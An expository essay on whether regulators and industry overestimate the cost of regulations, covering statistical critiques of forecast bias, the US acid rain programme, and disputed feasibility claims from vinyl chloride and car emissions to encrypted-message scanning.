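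Fraas and colleagues call the older reviews' conclusions largely suggestive, because the reviews were small, relied partly on unpublished work and overlapped in the rules they covered. For instance, nine of the rules in the 2005 count came from Harrington and colleagues. EPA also did case studies of four of its own rules and judged them insufficient to support broad conclusions about how it estimates costs.

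One reason for the shortage is that measuring a past cost can be harder than forecasting one. A forecaster can work from a model plant, but a researcher looking back needs companies' actual spending, which they often keep secret. Even when the spending is known, its purpose may be unclear. Harrington and Morgenstern mention electronic fuel injection, which spread through the car industry in the 1980s and made engines cleaner and more economical. Analysts still disagree about how much of its cost to attribute to clean-air rules, fuel-economy rules, and ordinary competition.

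### Why an unbiased forecaster can usually be too high

All these reviews found more overestimates than underestimates. Simpson, an economist at EPA, accepts this but argues that it doesn't prove bias, because errors can average to zero even when most forecasts are too high.

Suppose a regulator issues ten rules. Nine cost $70 million each, and the tenth goes badly wrong and costs $370 million, so the average is $100 million. A regulator who could not tell in advance which rule would go wrong, and who forecast $100 million for each, would be right about the total but too high for nine of the ten rules. This happens because the distribution of costs is skewed, with one very large cost pulling the average above the typical cost.

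Simpson gives several reasons to expect real costs to be skewed. The simplest is that total cost is the cost per plant multiplied by the number of plants. Occasionally both are large, which makes the total very large. Suppose that each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, in convenient units, independently of the other. The average total is then ½ × ½ = 0.25.

The chance that the total falls below some level *z* has two parts. If the cost per plant is below *z*, which has probability *z*, the total must also be below *z*. If the cost per plant is a higher value *x*, the number of plants has to be below *z*/*x*, and adding this up over all values of *x* from *z* to 1 gives *z* ln(1/*z*). For the average total, *z* = 0.25, the two parts add up to 0.25(1 + ln 4), or about 0.597. (Simpson prints 59.2%.) A regulator who forecast exactly the average would therefore overestimate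 the total about six times in ten. Simpson gets almost the same share, 59.1%, from a simulation based on a standard economic model of a polluting industry.

Innovation could have a similar effect. Engineers may find a cheap way to comply with most rules but not with a few, and those few could be expensive enough to raise the average cost to the forecast.

In the two-variable example, if forecasts within 25% count as accurate, about 61% of the remaining errors are overestimates. The White House's figure is 57% (16 out of 28), which an unbiased forecaster might well produce. For total cost in Harrington and colleagues' 1999 table, it is 86% (12 out of 14). If the rules were independent of each other, a result that lopsided would turn up less than one time in twenty. It would be less surprising if real costs are more skewed than in the example, which they may be. But in four of the twelve overestimates,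 firms complied very differently from how the agency had expected, and that seems at least as likely an explanation.

Simpson also criticises the average ratio of forecast to later cost, which people often quote to show how inflated forecasts are. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, so that 100 is an unbiased forecast. The ratio is 2 if the cost turns out to be 50 and ⅔ if it turns out to be 150. The average is 4/3, so forecasts appear to be a third too high. This happens even though the possible costs are not skewed, because dividing by a very low cost produces a huge ratio, while a very high cost can only push the ratio towards zero. If the possible costs were 10 and 190, the average ratio would be above 5, although 100 would still be an unbiased forecast.

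Dividing the later cost by the forecast removes the problem, since 50/100 and 150/100 average exactly 1. For the 18 real pairs of figures that Simpson collected, forecast divided by later cost averages about 1.9. Later cost divided by forecast averages about 1.1, which would suggest that the forecasts were slightly too *low*.

### A test on 18 cases

Simpson proposes a better test, which is to plot the later cost of each rule against its forecast and fit a straight line. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should start at zero and have a slope of 1, so that each extra dollar of forecast cost goes with an extra dollar of later cost. A slope well below 1 would mean forecasts are too high, at least for expensive rules.

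This test needs estimates of total cost made before and after each rule took effect, and few studies report both. Simpson could use only seven of Harrington and colleagues' 28 rules, three of the eight British ones, and the eight Dutch headings. The fitted line had a slope of 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084. The gap between 0.948 and 1 is smaller than the standard error, so chance could easily account for it. The line's intercept was also close enough to zero for chance to explain the difference. Simpson therefore could not reject the hypothesis that regulators' forecasts are unbiased, and a second version of the test, which gave less weight to expensive rules, led to the same conclusion.

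This test cannot settle much, though, because its result depends heavily on which rules are included. The Dutch headings account for 87% of the forecast cost in the sample, and they are the broad, well-measured categories in which errors are most likely to cancel. Without them, the slope for the other ten rules falls to about 0.48, which on its own would be fairly strong evidence that forecasts are too high. But that depends on a single rule, OSHA's limit on vinyl chloride, and leaving it out as well brings the slope back up to 0.94.

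The three British rules in Simpson's sample raise another problem. Officials clearly underestimated the costs of two and got the third right. MacLeod and colleagues found exactly two underestimates and one accurate forecast among their eight rules, so all five of their overestimates seem to have dropped out because they lacked comparable totals. This was presumably an accident, but it tilts the sample towards Simpson's conclusion.

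Simpson acknowledges most of these limits. The 18 cases happened to have good data, and agencies may have analysed them more carefully than usual. In the published version of the paper, Simpson warns that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited and noisy data is not a strong argument for accepting it. The test does not rule out a moderate bias, because the estimated slope of 0.948, taken at face value, is compatible with a true slope anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.13.

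The clearest finding is how far off individual forecasts were. The lowest, for a British hygiene rule that covered butchers' shops, was about a fifth of the later cost. The highest, for OSHA's lead rule, was 11.2 times the later cost; smelters had relied on respirators instead of much of the engineering that OSHA expected. Simpson concludes that regulators' forecasts may be inaccurate rather than biased, and that it would be premature to routinely revise them downwards. Cutting every estimate by a third would make some of them more accurate and others much less so.

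### What the critique does not reach

Simpson deliberately left industry's forecasts out of the test. Skewed costs could make an honest industry forecast too high most of the time, but they can't explain why industry's forecasts are higher than the regulator's for the same rule. Both are forecasting the same uncertain outcome, so if both were unbiased, neither should be consistently higher. Yet industry's forecast was higher for all seven car and fuel rules that Hwang and Peak list. Comparing two forecasts for the same rule therefore gives better evidence of exaggeration than comparing forecasts with outcomes across many rules.

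The record also lacks the rules that never took effect, which probably hides some of regulators' overestimates. If an agency's errors are random and it drops any rule that looks too expensive, it will drop many rules whose cost it overestimated and issue many whose cost it underestimated. Economists who study public works know this as a form of the winner's curse, in which planners choose the projects that look cheap, and some of those look cheap only because of a mistake. Harrington and colleagues see no reason in principle why the same thing should not happen with regulation. If it does, the rules on record should cost more than forecast, so the surplus of overestimates is stronger evidence that regulators tend to overestimate than it first appears.

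The strength of this effect depends on how often agencies drop rules because of their cost. Some American laws, including the part of the Clean Air Act that sets limits on outdoor air pollution, forbid agencies to consider cost. Harrington and Morgenstern describe a study by Scott Farrow of 69 proposed health and safety rules, seven of which the agencies abandoned after the White House sent them back. Those seven would have cost only slightly more per life saved than the rules that went ahead. The comparison is weak because so few rules were rejected, but it gives little sign that officials were rejecting the rules that looked most expensive.

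## Why do cost forecasts come out too high?

Cost forecasts sometimes come out much too high because somebody lied, but most of the known causes don't require dishonesty. The causes also differ in how much of the rule's benefit the public still gets. The public gets the full benefit if a rule costs half the forecast because engineers found a cheaper method, but loses roughly half of it if the cost is that low because half the firms ignored the rule.

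### Padding, caution and one-sided corrections

Firms may deliberately report a high cost when they expect a moderate one, in order to weaken or stop a rule. This strategic overstatement is hard to prove because an honest firm might give the same figure. Harrington and colleagues describe a company analyst who has to estimate what a proposed rule would cost. Finding the cheapest way to comply would take engineers' time, and the rule may change or never arrive, so the analyst quotes the price of equipment already on the market. The engineers work out the cheapest way to comply once the rule is final.

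Regulators have their own reasons to estimate the maximum cost instead of the average. Many American pollution laws require the agency to base its limits on technology that is "available" or "achievable", so it has to identify and price a method that works. Firms may use any method that meets the limit. If the agency correctly prices its method at $100,000, no firm needs to pay more than that, and some will find a cheaper one. EPA's office for industrial water pollution routinely aimed for an upper bound, partly because an underestimate could weaken a rule in court. An upper bound is not dishonest if the agency labels it as one, and the benefit stays the same.

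Forecasts can also come out too high because low estimates are more likely to be corrected than high ones. Suppose a rule will cost 100, and the agency is equally likely to estimate 50, 100 or 150. Firms protest against the estimate of 50 and supply data that bring it up to 100, but nobody protests against 150. The average published estimate is then about 117, although nobody has said anything false. Harrington and colleagues think OSHA would probably have caught its formaldehyde error if the error had made the rule look cheap. They also cite a study of EPA's water pollution rules from 1972 to 1978, which found that the affected industries sent most of the comments and nearly all the detailed ones. Over successive drafts of those rules, EPA's cost estimates rose and its limits became looser.

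### When the benefit shrinks too

Officials often soften a rule after estimating its cost. Harrington and colleagues cite a review of twelve rules, all of which became cheaper during drafting. Officials make some changes days before publication, without involving the agency's economists. Harrington and colleagues believe that many changes are never included in the published estimate, though they know of no formal study. The omission is usually careless, but agencies also have a reputation for proposing stricter rules than they want so that they have something to concede. How a change affects the rule's benefits depends on what is changed. Simpler record-keeping may not reduce them at all, whereas an exemption for part of an industry leaves that part's pollution in place.

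A wrong baseline, like the one in OSHA's asbestos forecast, is usually an honest mistake. The rule changes less than the agency expected, so its cost and benefit are both smaller than forecast, even though the air ends up as clean as the agency predicted.

Incomplete compliance also reduces both, as with the coke ovens, but in this case the air stays dirtier. If anyone is dishonest, it is the firms that break the rule, and the forecaster may have done nothing wrong. A rule that is expensive to follow can even have a low total cost, because the expense gives firms more reason to avoid it.

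### Innovation, and the time it takes

Unforeseen innovation is the most popular explanation for high forecasts, and the most welcome, because it cuts the cost of a rule without cutting the benefit. Within a year of OSHA's 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, a company had commercialized an unforeseen process for stripping the gas out of plastic resin. Some innovations are much simpler. Officials setting a limit for the pesticide hexachlorobenzene in cattle expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three cows.

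A forecaster who ignores future inventions isn't being dishonest, and counting on them would be risky. For OSHA's lead rule, officials expected new smelting technologies that were not widely used some 15 years later.

Innovation also takes time, as the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) illustrates. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, foams and solvents. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to restrict them because they damage the ozone layer. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts from before and after the agreement with later market prices. Forecasts from May 1986 were much too high for two of the main CFCs and slightly too low for a third, a solvent.

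In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, the chemical that replaced CFCs in most new American car air conditioners from 1991. Companies searched hard for substitutes while governments were negotiating. Harrington and colleagues therefore suspect that if regulators impose a rule at once, the cost will often be closer to the original forecast. If an industry wins a delay by predicting ruinous costs, then uses the time to find a cheap way to comply, it will later look as if it had been lying. But the pollution continues during the delay.

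Later forecasts, made in August 1988, fit this account because they turned out too low. According to Harrington and colleagues, Hammitt attributes part of that error to later amendments that sped up the phase-out, so companies had to cut their use before the cheap substitutes were ready. The comparison is only suggestive, since different organisations made the 1986 and 1988 forecasts. Extra time also does not always help. EPA's 1992 programme of stricter car inspections started years late, and each unit of pollution it removed still cost more than forecast.

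### Sulphur dioxide: a tenfold error that mostly wasn't

Campaigners' favourite example is the American programme against acid rain. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants. The government gave power companies a limited number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, which they could use, sell or save. The first phase began in 1995 and covered the 263 most polluting generating units. The second began in 2000, covered nearly all fossil-fuel plants, and capped emissions at about half their 1980 level.

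In 1997 EPA's head, Carol Browner, reminded Congress of industry's forecast of $1,500 a ton, when SO2 allowances were selling for less than $100. The price recovered to about $150 by the end of the decade, which still suggests a tenfold exaggeration. But Fortnightly, a magazine for the utility industry, replied that the initial forecasts for the full programme had been only $225 to $500. Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998), in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, give the same range and deny that any initial estimate exceeded $1,000.

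That denial seems to go too far, because a figure that high did exist for a market that worked badly. Burtraw (1998), in *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits of the U.S. Acid Rain Program*, describes a 1990 study that put the cost, in 1995 dollars, at $742 to $1,032 a ton if trading worked perfectly and $1,935 if it didn't. The higher figure is roughly $1,500 in the prices of the late 1980s. Burtraw prefers a forecast that the consultants ICF made for EPA before Congress voted, of $579 to $760 for the last ton removed once the programme was in full force.

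ICF's figure was for about 2010, so it has to be discounted to compare it with a price from 1998. A company that can save allowances will pay today only what a future allowance is worth to it now. Burtraw says this cuts the forecast by about two-thirds, to roughly $190 to $250, which implies an interest rate of nearly 10% a year. At 6%, discounting only halves the forecast, to about $290 to $380. Compared with a price of $150, ICF's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

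The price of an allowance is also a poor measure of the average cost of removing a ton. In a well-functioning market, the price equals the cost of the last ton removed, which is the most expensive one worth removing, so it should be above the average. But *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* (Montero and Ellerman, 1998) reports an average cost of $187 a ton in 1995, while allowances averaged about $105 in 1995–96.

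The high forecasts themselves helped lower the price of allowances. In 1992 and 1993, companies expected allowances to be expensive, so some ordered scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from a plant's exhaust. Suppose a scrubber costs $200 per ton removed to build and $70 to run. Nobody would build it if they expected allowances to sell for $105, but once it is built, the owner will keep running it as long as allowances sell for more than $70. Those scrubbers kept removing sulphur, so fewer companies needed allowances and the price fell further.

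Companies removed about 3.9 million tons in 1995. Multiplying that by the allowance price gives about $410 million, but the companies spent about $726 million, or $832 million according to a second study. ICF had forecast $450 million to $860 million a year for the first phase, so its forecast of total cost was about right.

Later allowance prices were an even worse guide to the cost of cutting emissions. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that allowances passed $1,200 in 2005, mainly because the government was preparing to tighten the cap. By 2012, they sold for 56 cents because new state-level limits had left companies with almost no use for them.

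Costs did still fall. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, estimated what it cost hundreds of generating units to cut emissions by switching to coal with less sulphur. For a typical first-phase unit, the cost of removing one more ton fell by about $250 between 1985 and 1995. Cheaper fuel accounted for about $200 of this and better technology for about $50. The table combines their results with details from Harrington and colleagues and from Schmalensee and Stavins.

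| | What happened | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better scrubbers | They removed about 95% of the sulphur dioxide, where forecasters expected 80–85%, and broke down less often | The cost of scrubbing fell by half, but coal switching set the cost of the last ton |
| Coal blending | Older boilers could burn up to 40% low-sulphur coal, where forecasters expected 5% | Part of the $50 fall from technology |
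| Cheaper rail transport | The cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest more than halved between 1979 and 1993 | Much of the $200 fall from fuel prices |
| Trading | Companies traded less than they profitably could have | No saving in 1995 or 1996 compared with a uniform emission limit; perhaps $784 million a year by 2010 |

Carlson and colleagues calculate that companies under the programme in the last row spent $832 million in 1995, more than the $802 million that a uniform limit on emission rates would have cost. The $784 million saving is a forecast, and Chan (2014) later estimated that the programme saved only $265 million to $380 million a year. Letting companies choose how to cut emissions may have saved as much as trading did. Carlson and colleagues projected that in 2010 compulsory scrubbers would cost $2.6 billion a year, a uniform limit that left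 the method open $1.8 billion, and efficient trading $1.0 billion.

Montero and Ellerman explain a different gap, between a 1993 forecast of $273 and the $106 their model gives after they correct the forecast's assumptions. They attribute 60% of the difference to the unexpected spread of cheap western coal and 27% to investments that companies could not undo. The rest came from plants that joined the programme voluntarily and from heavier use of plants with scrubbers. Cheap coal has the largest share in both studies, which is reassuring because they used different methods.

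Railways had become cheaper mainly because Congress deregulated them, starting in 1976. Emissions were already falling before the acid rain law took effect, and Schmalensee and Stavins credit deregulation with about a third of the early reductions. The law therefore cost less, and did less to clean the air, than it appeared to. But Burtraw also points out that the programme made coal mines, railways and scrubber makers compete for the same customers, so it may have caused some of the price falls itself. The benefits were still far larger than expected, because researchers later found that fine sulphate particles were much more harmful to health than previously thought.

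Industry probably also overstated costs somewhat for strategic reasons. The best evidence comes from earlier bills whose costs industry and government each estimated. For a 1983 bill, an industry study forecast $11.5 billion a year and a government study $7.9 billion. For a 1986 bill, industry forecast $7.5 billion, and the two government estimates ranged from $3.4 billion to $6.2 billion. So industry's figures were about 1.2 to 2.2 times the government's. Some of that difference could be honest error. The 1986 industry study forecast that demand would push up the price of low-sulphur coal, which was reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

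### Who gains from a low figure?

Low cost forecasts help the promoters of public works get their projects approved, and these projects are notorious for going over budget. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s, reportedly gave legislators absurdly low estimates on purpose, then returned with much higher ones once construction was under way and the legislators were too embarrassed to stop. Harrington and colleagues also cite a study of rail projects in eight American cities, where local officials underestimated the costs and grossly overestimated the number of passengers. Federal subsidies favoured expensive projects, which gave officials a reason to make optimistic forecasts. A public works agency and its contractors want the project to grow and have little reason to publicise its cost, whereas a regulated firm will complain loudly if a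 regulator's estimate is too low.

Incentives don't explain every overrun. The French engineers who tried to dig a canal through Panama in the 1880s at first underestimated the job in good faith, because their experience at Suez had misled them. For some kinds of project, such as federal water projects, forecasters tended to overestimate costs instead.

Harrington and colleagues ask why, if new technology so often makes rules cheaper than expected, it so rarely does the same for public works. Part of the answer may be that many rules set a result and let firms look for the cheapest way to reach it, while a city that has decided to build a railway can't switch to a cheaper alternative. But the contrast also suggests that forecasters' incentives explain more of the overestimates, and innovation less, than people usually think.

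Some regulated firms gain from low estimates too. A firm that can comply cheaply may welcome a rule that hurts its competitors more, a motive economists call "raising rivals' costs". It would then want the rule to look affordable. The usual example is DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, which held patents on several promising substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* that international rules offered DuPont new and more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable.

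DuPont was not a consistent supporter, however. In a letter quoted in the Greenpeace report *Du Pont*, the company's chair told US senators in March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol, that the science did not yet point to a need for dramatic cuts. The case is therefore better evidence that a firm can profit from a rule than that it will forecast low costs to get one.

The type of rule can also reverse firms' incentive to overstate costs. If a regulator plans to charge a fee for each ton of pollution, firms gain by understating the cost of clean-up, because the regulator may then decide that a low fee is enough. Firms gain by overstating the cost if the regulator plans to issue a fixed number of permits, because the regulator may then issue more.

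## When has "it cannot be done" proved false, and when true?

A firm that says nobody can meet a rule is predicting what engineers will be able to do by a certain date, rather than disputing how much compliance will cost. Some of these predictions failed within months, while others still hold.

### Vinyl chloride

The best-known case in which "it cannot be done" proved false concerns vinyl chloride, the gas from which factories make PVC plastic. In January 1974 the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from one of its plants had died of a liver cancer that strikes no more than 20 to 30 people a year. In April OSHA cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50 as an emergency measure. In October it set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over the working day.

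Trade associations said that any vinyl chloride exposure limit below 50 ppm was "all but impossible to meet" and would mean liquidating a major industry, according to quotations that campaigners collected in the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*. OSHA's own consultant, Foster D. Snell, also thought 1 ppm could not be met. According to the Second Circuit's summary in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), Snell found that producers of the gas could reduce average exposure to 2–5 ppm and PVC makers to 10–15 ppm, but that going further was uncertain or infeasible. Snell expected the price of the gas to rise by 4% at 2–5 ppm, but by 72% if exposure had to be undetectable. Snell also made the well-known forecast that compliance would cost about $1 billion.

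OSHA set the limit anyway. It conceded that no plant had reached 1 ppm and that any estimate of what was feasible was partly subjective. Its best evidence was that Goodrich had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in about half a year. Manufacturers sued, and lost in January 1975. The judges pointed out that industry had made similar predictions about the emergency limit of 50 ppm, then improved vastly within weeks. They also ruled that OSHA may set standards that require new technology. The Environmental Law Reporter commentary *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* criticized the judges for dealing "almost cursorily" with whether industry could comply.

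According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the main producers complied fully within 18 months and spent $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the consultant's estimate. They lost a little production capacity. The unforeseen process for stripping gas out of the resin made compliance easier, but OSHA had predicted most of what firms did, which was to seal leaks, improve ventilation, redesign reactors and automate the work. At many PVC plants, workers had been climbing into the reactors to chip residue off the walls, although other plants already used machines or high-pressure water.

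The rule let firms issue respirators where engineering could not bring the air down to 1 ppm, so full compliance doesn't prove that the air in every workplace reached that level. But the claim that the industry could not survive the rule was false.

### Car emissions

The carmakers' claims in the 1970s were closer to the truth. In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 1975-model cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides to follow in 1976. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes such limits as "technology forcing", meaning that firms can't meet them with existing technology. Congress knew it was taking a risk, so it let EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if the technology was not available.

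Before the law passed, General Motors' president, E. N. Cole, told senators in a letter printed in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970) that the goals were "not technologically possible within the time frame required". Cole admitted that some experimental cars already had very low emissions, but said the difficulty was making millions of cars that would stay that clean for 50,000 miles in the hands of ordinary drivers.

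In March 1972 GM vice president Ernest Starkman described this difficulty in detail at a hearing published in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (1972). GM had tested 380 cars and more than 600 catalysts, the materials in a catalytic converter that turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Individual test cars met the 1975 limits when they had run less than 500 miles, but none met them for the full 50,000, and some promising catalysts lasted less than 5,000. Starkman said GM needed more than the 22 months left before certification began. His claim was about the deadline, and he supported it with test results that others could check.

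EPA nevertheless refused a suspension in May 1972, and the manufacturers sued. The D.C. Circuit divided the burden of proof in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The companies, which held the test data, had to produce it and show that the technology was probably not available. They had done so, because only one of about 500 test cars had met the limits and no car with a complete 1975 system had run 50,000 miles. EPA could still refuse the suspension based on its forecast that the cars would pass in time, but it had to show that its forecasting method was reliable.

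EPA predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For Ford's cars, it used a factor of about 0.8, which meant that they would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles by EPA's factor, within the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 grams by the Academy's. EPA never explained why Ford's cars should not deteriorate. It had even less evidence for GM, which had no test cars with the best type of catalyst, so it assumed that a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on GM's engines.

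The judges also compared the harm from each possible mistake. If EPA wrongly granted a suspension, the extra pollution would be modest, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. If EPA wrongly refused one, it could disrupt an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. EPA might then have to relax the limits at the last minute, which would hurt whichever company had done most to meet them, probably Ford, because its cars would cost more and drive worse than its rivals'. The judges sent the case back to EPA without finding that the limits were impossible to meet.

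In April 1973 EPA granted the extra year (the decision is reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). It set interim limits that it expected to require converters on all new cars in California, about a tenth of the national market, but not on most cars elsewhere. Manufacturers had warned that a national launch could halt production. In testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, Starkman said it was "conceivable that complete stoppage" would follow if GM had to fit converters to all its 1975 models.

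By 1975, GM had catalytic converters in 85% of its cars, though in 1973 it had said that fitting them to its 1975 models was out of the question, according to an article from *Science* reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975). The article adds that the converters saved more in fuel than they cost. GM had clearly been too pessimistic about converters, but these cars met only the interim emission limits, which were easier than the original ones.

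Congress and EPA repeatedly postponed the original limits, so the hydrocarbon limit didn't take effect until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxides limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1 gram and, according to Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, kept the old figure only as a research objective. Engineering probably wasn't the main obstacle by then, because some 1977 California models already met the stricter hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits proposed for 1979, according to a fact sheet in that year's Congressional Record.

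### Honda's engine

Honda, a small Japanese competitor, met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter while American companies were asking for more time. According to *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980), each cylinder had a small extra chamber around the spark plug, and this chamber received a mixture rich in fuel. The spark lit the rich mixture, which then ignited a much leaner one in the main cylinder. The lean mixture burned slowly enough to consume most of the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but at a low enough temperature to limit nitrogen oxides.

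Honda had entered the car business late and could not match the range of models that Toyota and Nissan offered, so it had a strong commercial reason to solve the problem. At one stage, about 70% of its research staff were working on the engine. Time's *Honda Comes Clean* reported that the engine was the first to pass all of EPA's tests for 1975, and that Honda no longer wanted a postponement.

Detroit's engineers replied that the design wasted fuel, lacked power and would not suit large V-8 engines. Abernathy and Ronan say that tests by EPA, Honda and others disproved all this. The *Science* article, however, reports that in 1975 most people still thought the engine was suitable only for small cars. Even if the design worked, the industry also needed enough factories to build it. In its 1973 decision, EPA noted that nobody in the proceedings seriously argued that the industry could meet demand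 in 1975 without conventional engines. Honda had shown that a car could meet the limits, but not that the whole industry could do so by 1975. That was never tested, because the suspension meant that companies did not have to try.

### The courts' test, and a rule that passed it

American courts have since settled on the "typical firm, most operations" test from the silica case to decide whether a workplace rule is feasible. The test goes back to *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a case about OSHA's limit on lead. OSHA needs to show only a reasonable possibility that a typical firm can comply. It may rely on technology that does not exist yet if substantial evidence shows that companies working hard and in good faith could develop it by the deadline. The rule stands even if a few jobs still require respirators.

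To establish that a rule is economically feasible, OSHA has to make a reasonable estimate of the cost and show that it probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. OSHA does not have to show that the benefits exceed the costs, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1981 in a case about cotton dust. Because the test covers the industry as a whole, a company gains little by proving that it would go bankrupt or that one of its processes could never comply. The company can still argue that the rule is infeasible for its own plant if OSHA later tries to penalise it.

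Both tests require OSHA and the judges to make predictions, and in the case on lead exposure they seem to have predicted wrongly. The 1978 rule cut permitted exposure from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It affected dozens of industries, and one of the hardest cases was the secondary smelters, which recover lead from old car batteries. The Office of Technology Assessment found broad agreement that conventional equipment could greatly reduce exposure, and substantial evidence that most plants could reach 100 micrograms. To reach 50, OSHA counted on rebuilt plants, a new smelting process called Bergsoe, and eventually a switch to extracting lead chemically instead of melting it, and it gave the smelters five years. The judges were badly split but accepted this.

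The only American secondary smelter that used the Bergsoe process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. In 1994 the chemical method was still "on the horizon", and most smelters did not even meet the old limit of 200 micrograms. They relied on respirators, protective clothing and better hygiene. Workers' blood lead levels still fell appreciably, partly because there was less lead in the environment.

This outcome doesn't prove the doubters right, because the smelters invested far less than OSHA had assumed. Their capital spending on the rule came to no more than $20 million in 1992 dollars, against the $150 million OSHA forecast in the early 1980s. Enforcement was weak, and the price of lead fell sharply after 1979, which left the smelters little money to invest. The office says capable analysts still disagree about what the case shows. The technology OSHA was counting on did not arrive, but it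 is unclear whether the smelters could have met the limit if OSHA had forced them to spend what it expected.

### When somebody else has to make it work

A company can do everything in its power and still be unable to comply with a rule. In 1990 California required electric cars to make up 2% of the cars that the largest carmakers offered for sale in the state in 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. GM had shown a working electric prototype earlier in 1990, so such a car could clearly be built. The carmakers argued that the batteries were too heavy and expensive, and that too few people would buy the cars.

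A panel of battery experts that California appointed largely agreed with the carmakers about batteries, reporting in 1995 that advanced types would not be ready in commercial quantities by 1998. In 1996 the state dropped its quotas for 1998 to 2002, and it later let hybrids and very clean petrol cars count towards the 2003 quota. GM built only about 1,100 of its electric model, the EV1. Critics accused GM of never seriously trying to sell it, which is hard to disprove, but other carmakers also failed to find a mass market at the time. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids did not reach 10% of new car sales in California until about 2021. The carmakers were right about the deadline, though not about electric cars in general.

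In 1988 OSHA wrote a rule that depended on a service nobody offered. It allowed factories to use a sensor to start a mechanical press once the operator's hands were out of the way, a system already common in Europe, but only if an independent body certified each installation. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, no insurer or testing company came forward, because the fees were too small to justify the risk of being sued after an accident. By 1995 no American factory had installed the system. Using it was optional, so nobody was punished, but a compulsory rule of the same kind would have been impossible to obey.

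American oil refiners faced penalties because other companies failed to make enough of a fuel. A 2007 law required refiners to use rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from grasses, wood and crop waste. The target for 2012 was 500 million gallons, but EPA had to lower it if it expected production to fall short, and cut it to 8.65 million. Producers delivered only about 20,000 gallons. EPA had also forecast several million gallons for the previous two years, when producers made none that qualified. Refiners had to buy credits from the government in place of the missing fuel.

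In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), judges threw out EPA's 2012 biofuel figure because the agency had deliberately leaned towards a high forecast to encourage the new industry, when it had to aim for accuracy. They also rejected EPA's comparison with technology-forcing rules like those for cars. A carmaker can respond to pressure by improving its cars, but refiners had to buy the biofuel from other companies, so fining them did little to make producers work harder. The credits didn't reward anyone for solving the technical problem either. The target for 2022 was 16 billion gallons, but EPA eventually required only 630 million, most of which came from gas collected at places such as landfills.

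### Scanning encrypted messages

The dispute over encrypted messages differs from all these cases, where someone might one day have invented or sold what was missing. In services such as WhatsApp and Signal, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to read a message. Governments in Britain and the European Union have wanted such services to detect images of child sexual abuse. The companies replied that they could not do this without breaking the guarantee that nobody else can examine what people send.

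A company that cannot read messages on its servers can still use software to scan them on the user's phone before encryption. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos on people's phones against a database of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Within weeks, outside programmers had produced harmless images that the software wrongly matched to other images. Apple put the plan on hold, then abandoned it in 2022.

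Fourteen security researchers, most of them academics and including the cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argued in 2021 that scanning on phones would be risky even if the matching were accurate. A phone that can search for one kind of image can search for any other kind, and the user has no reliable way to check what is on the list. Governments could demand additions to the list, and criminals could try to hijack the scanner. Hundreds of other scientists later signed open letters making similar points. Two senior technical officials from Britain's intelligence and cybersecurity agencies disagreed, arguing in 2022 that scanning on phones could be made safe enough.

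The companies could comply by weakening their product, but they cannot let an outsider learn about the contents of a message while guaranteeing that no outsider can. More engineers or a later deadline would not remove that contradiction, although better design might reduce the damage. Britain passed a law in 2023 that lets its regulator order services to use approved scanning technology. Shortly before it passed, a minister told Parliament that the regulator would do so only where technically feasible.

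### What separated the true claims from the false ones

These are a few famous disputes, so they can't show how often claims of impossibility are true, but they do suggest which evidence to look for.

A rival that already complies is stronger evidence that a rule can be met than a prototype is. GM's electric car and the Bergsoe smelter both worked, but neither showed that an industry could afford to meet the rule. Honda was about to sell an engine that met the limits, and it stood to gain if they stayed in place. But a rival can expose a false claim only if it is free to compete. In 1969 the US government sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled, and Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* notes that the settlement barred them from sharing research on emissions. The ban made collusion harder but also left everyone with less information,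 a loss that EPA's hearings partly made up for.

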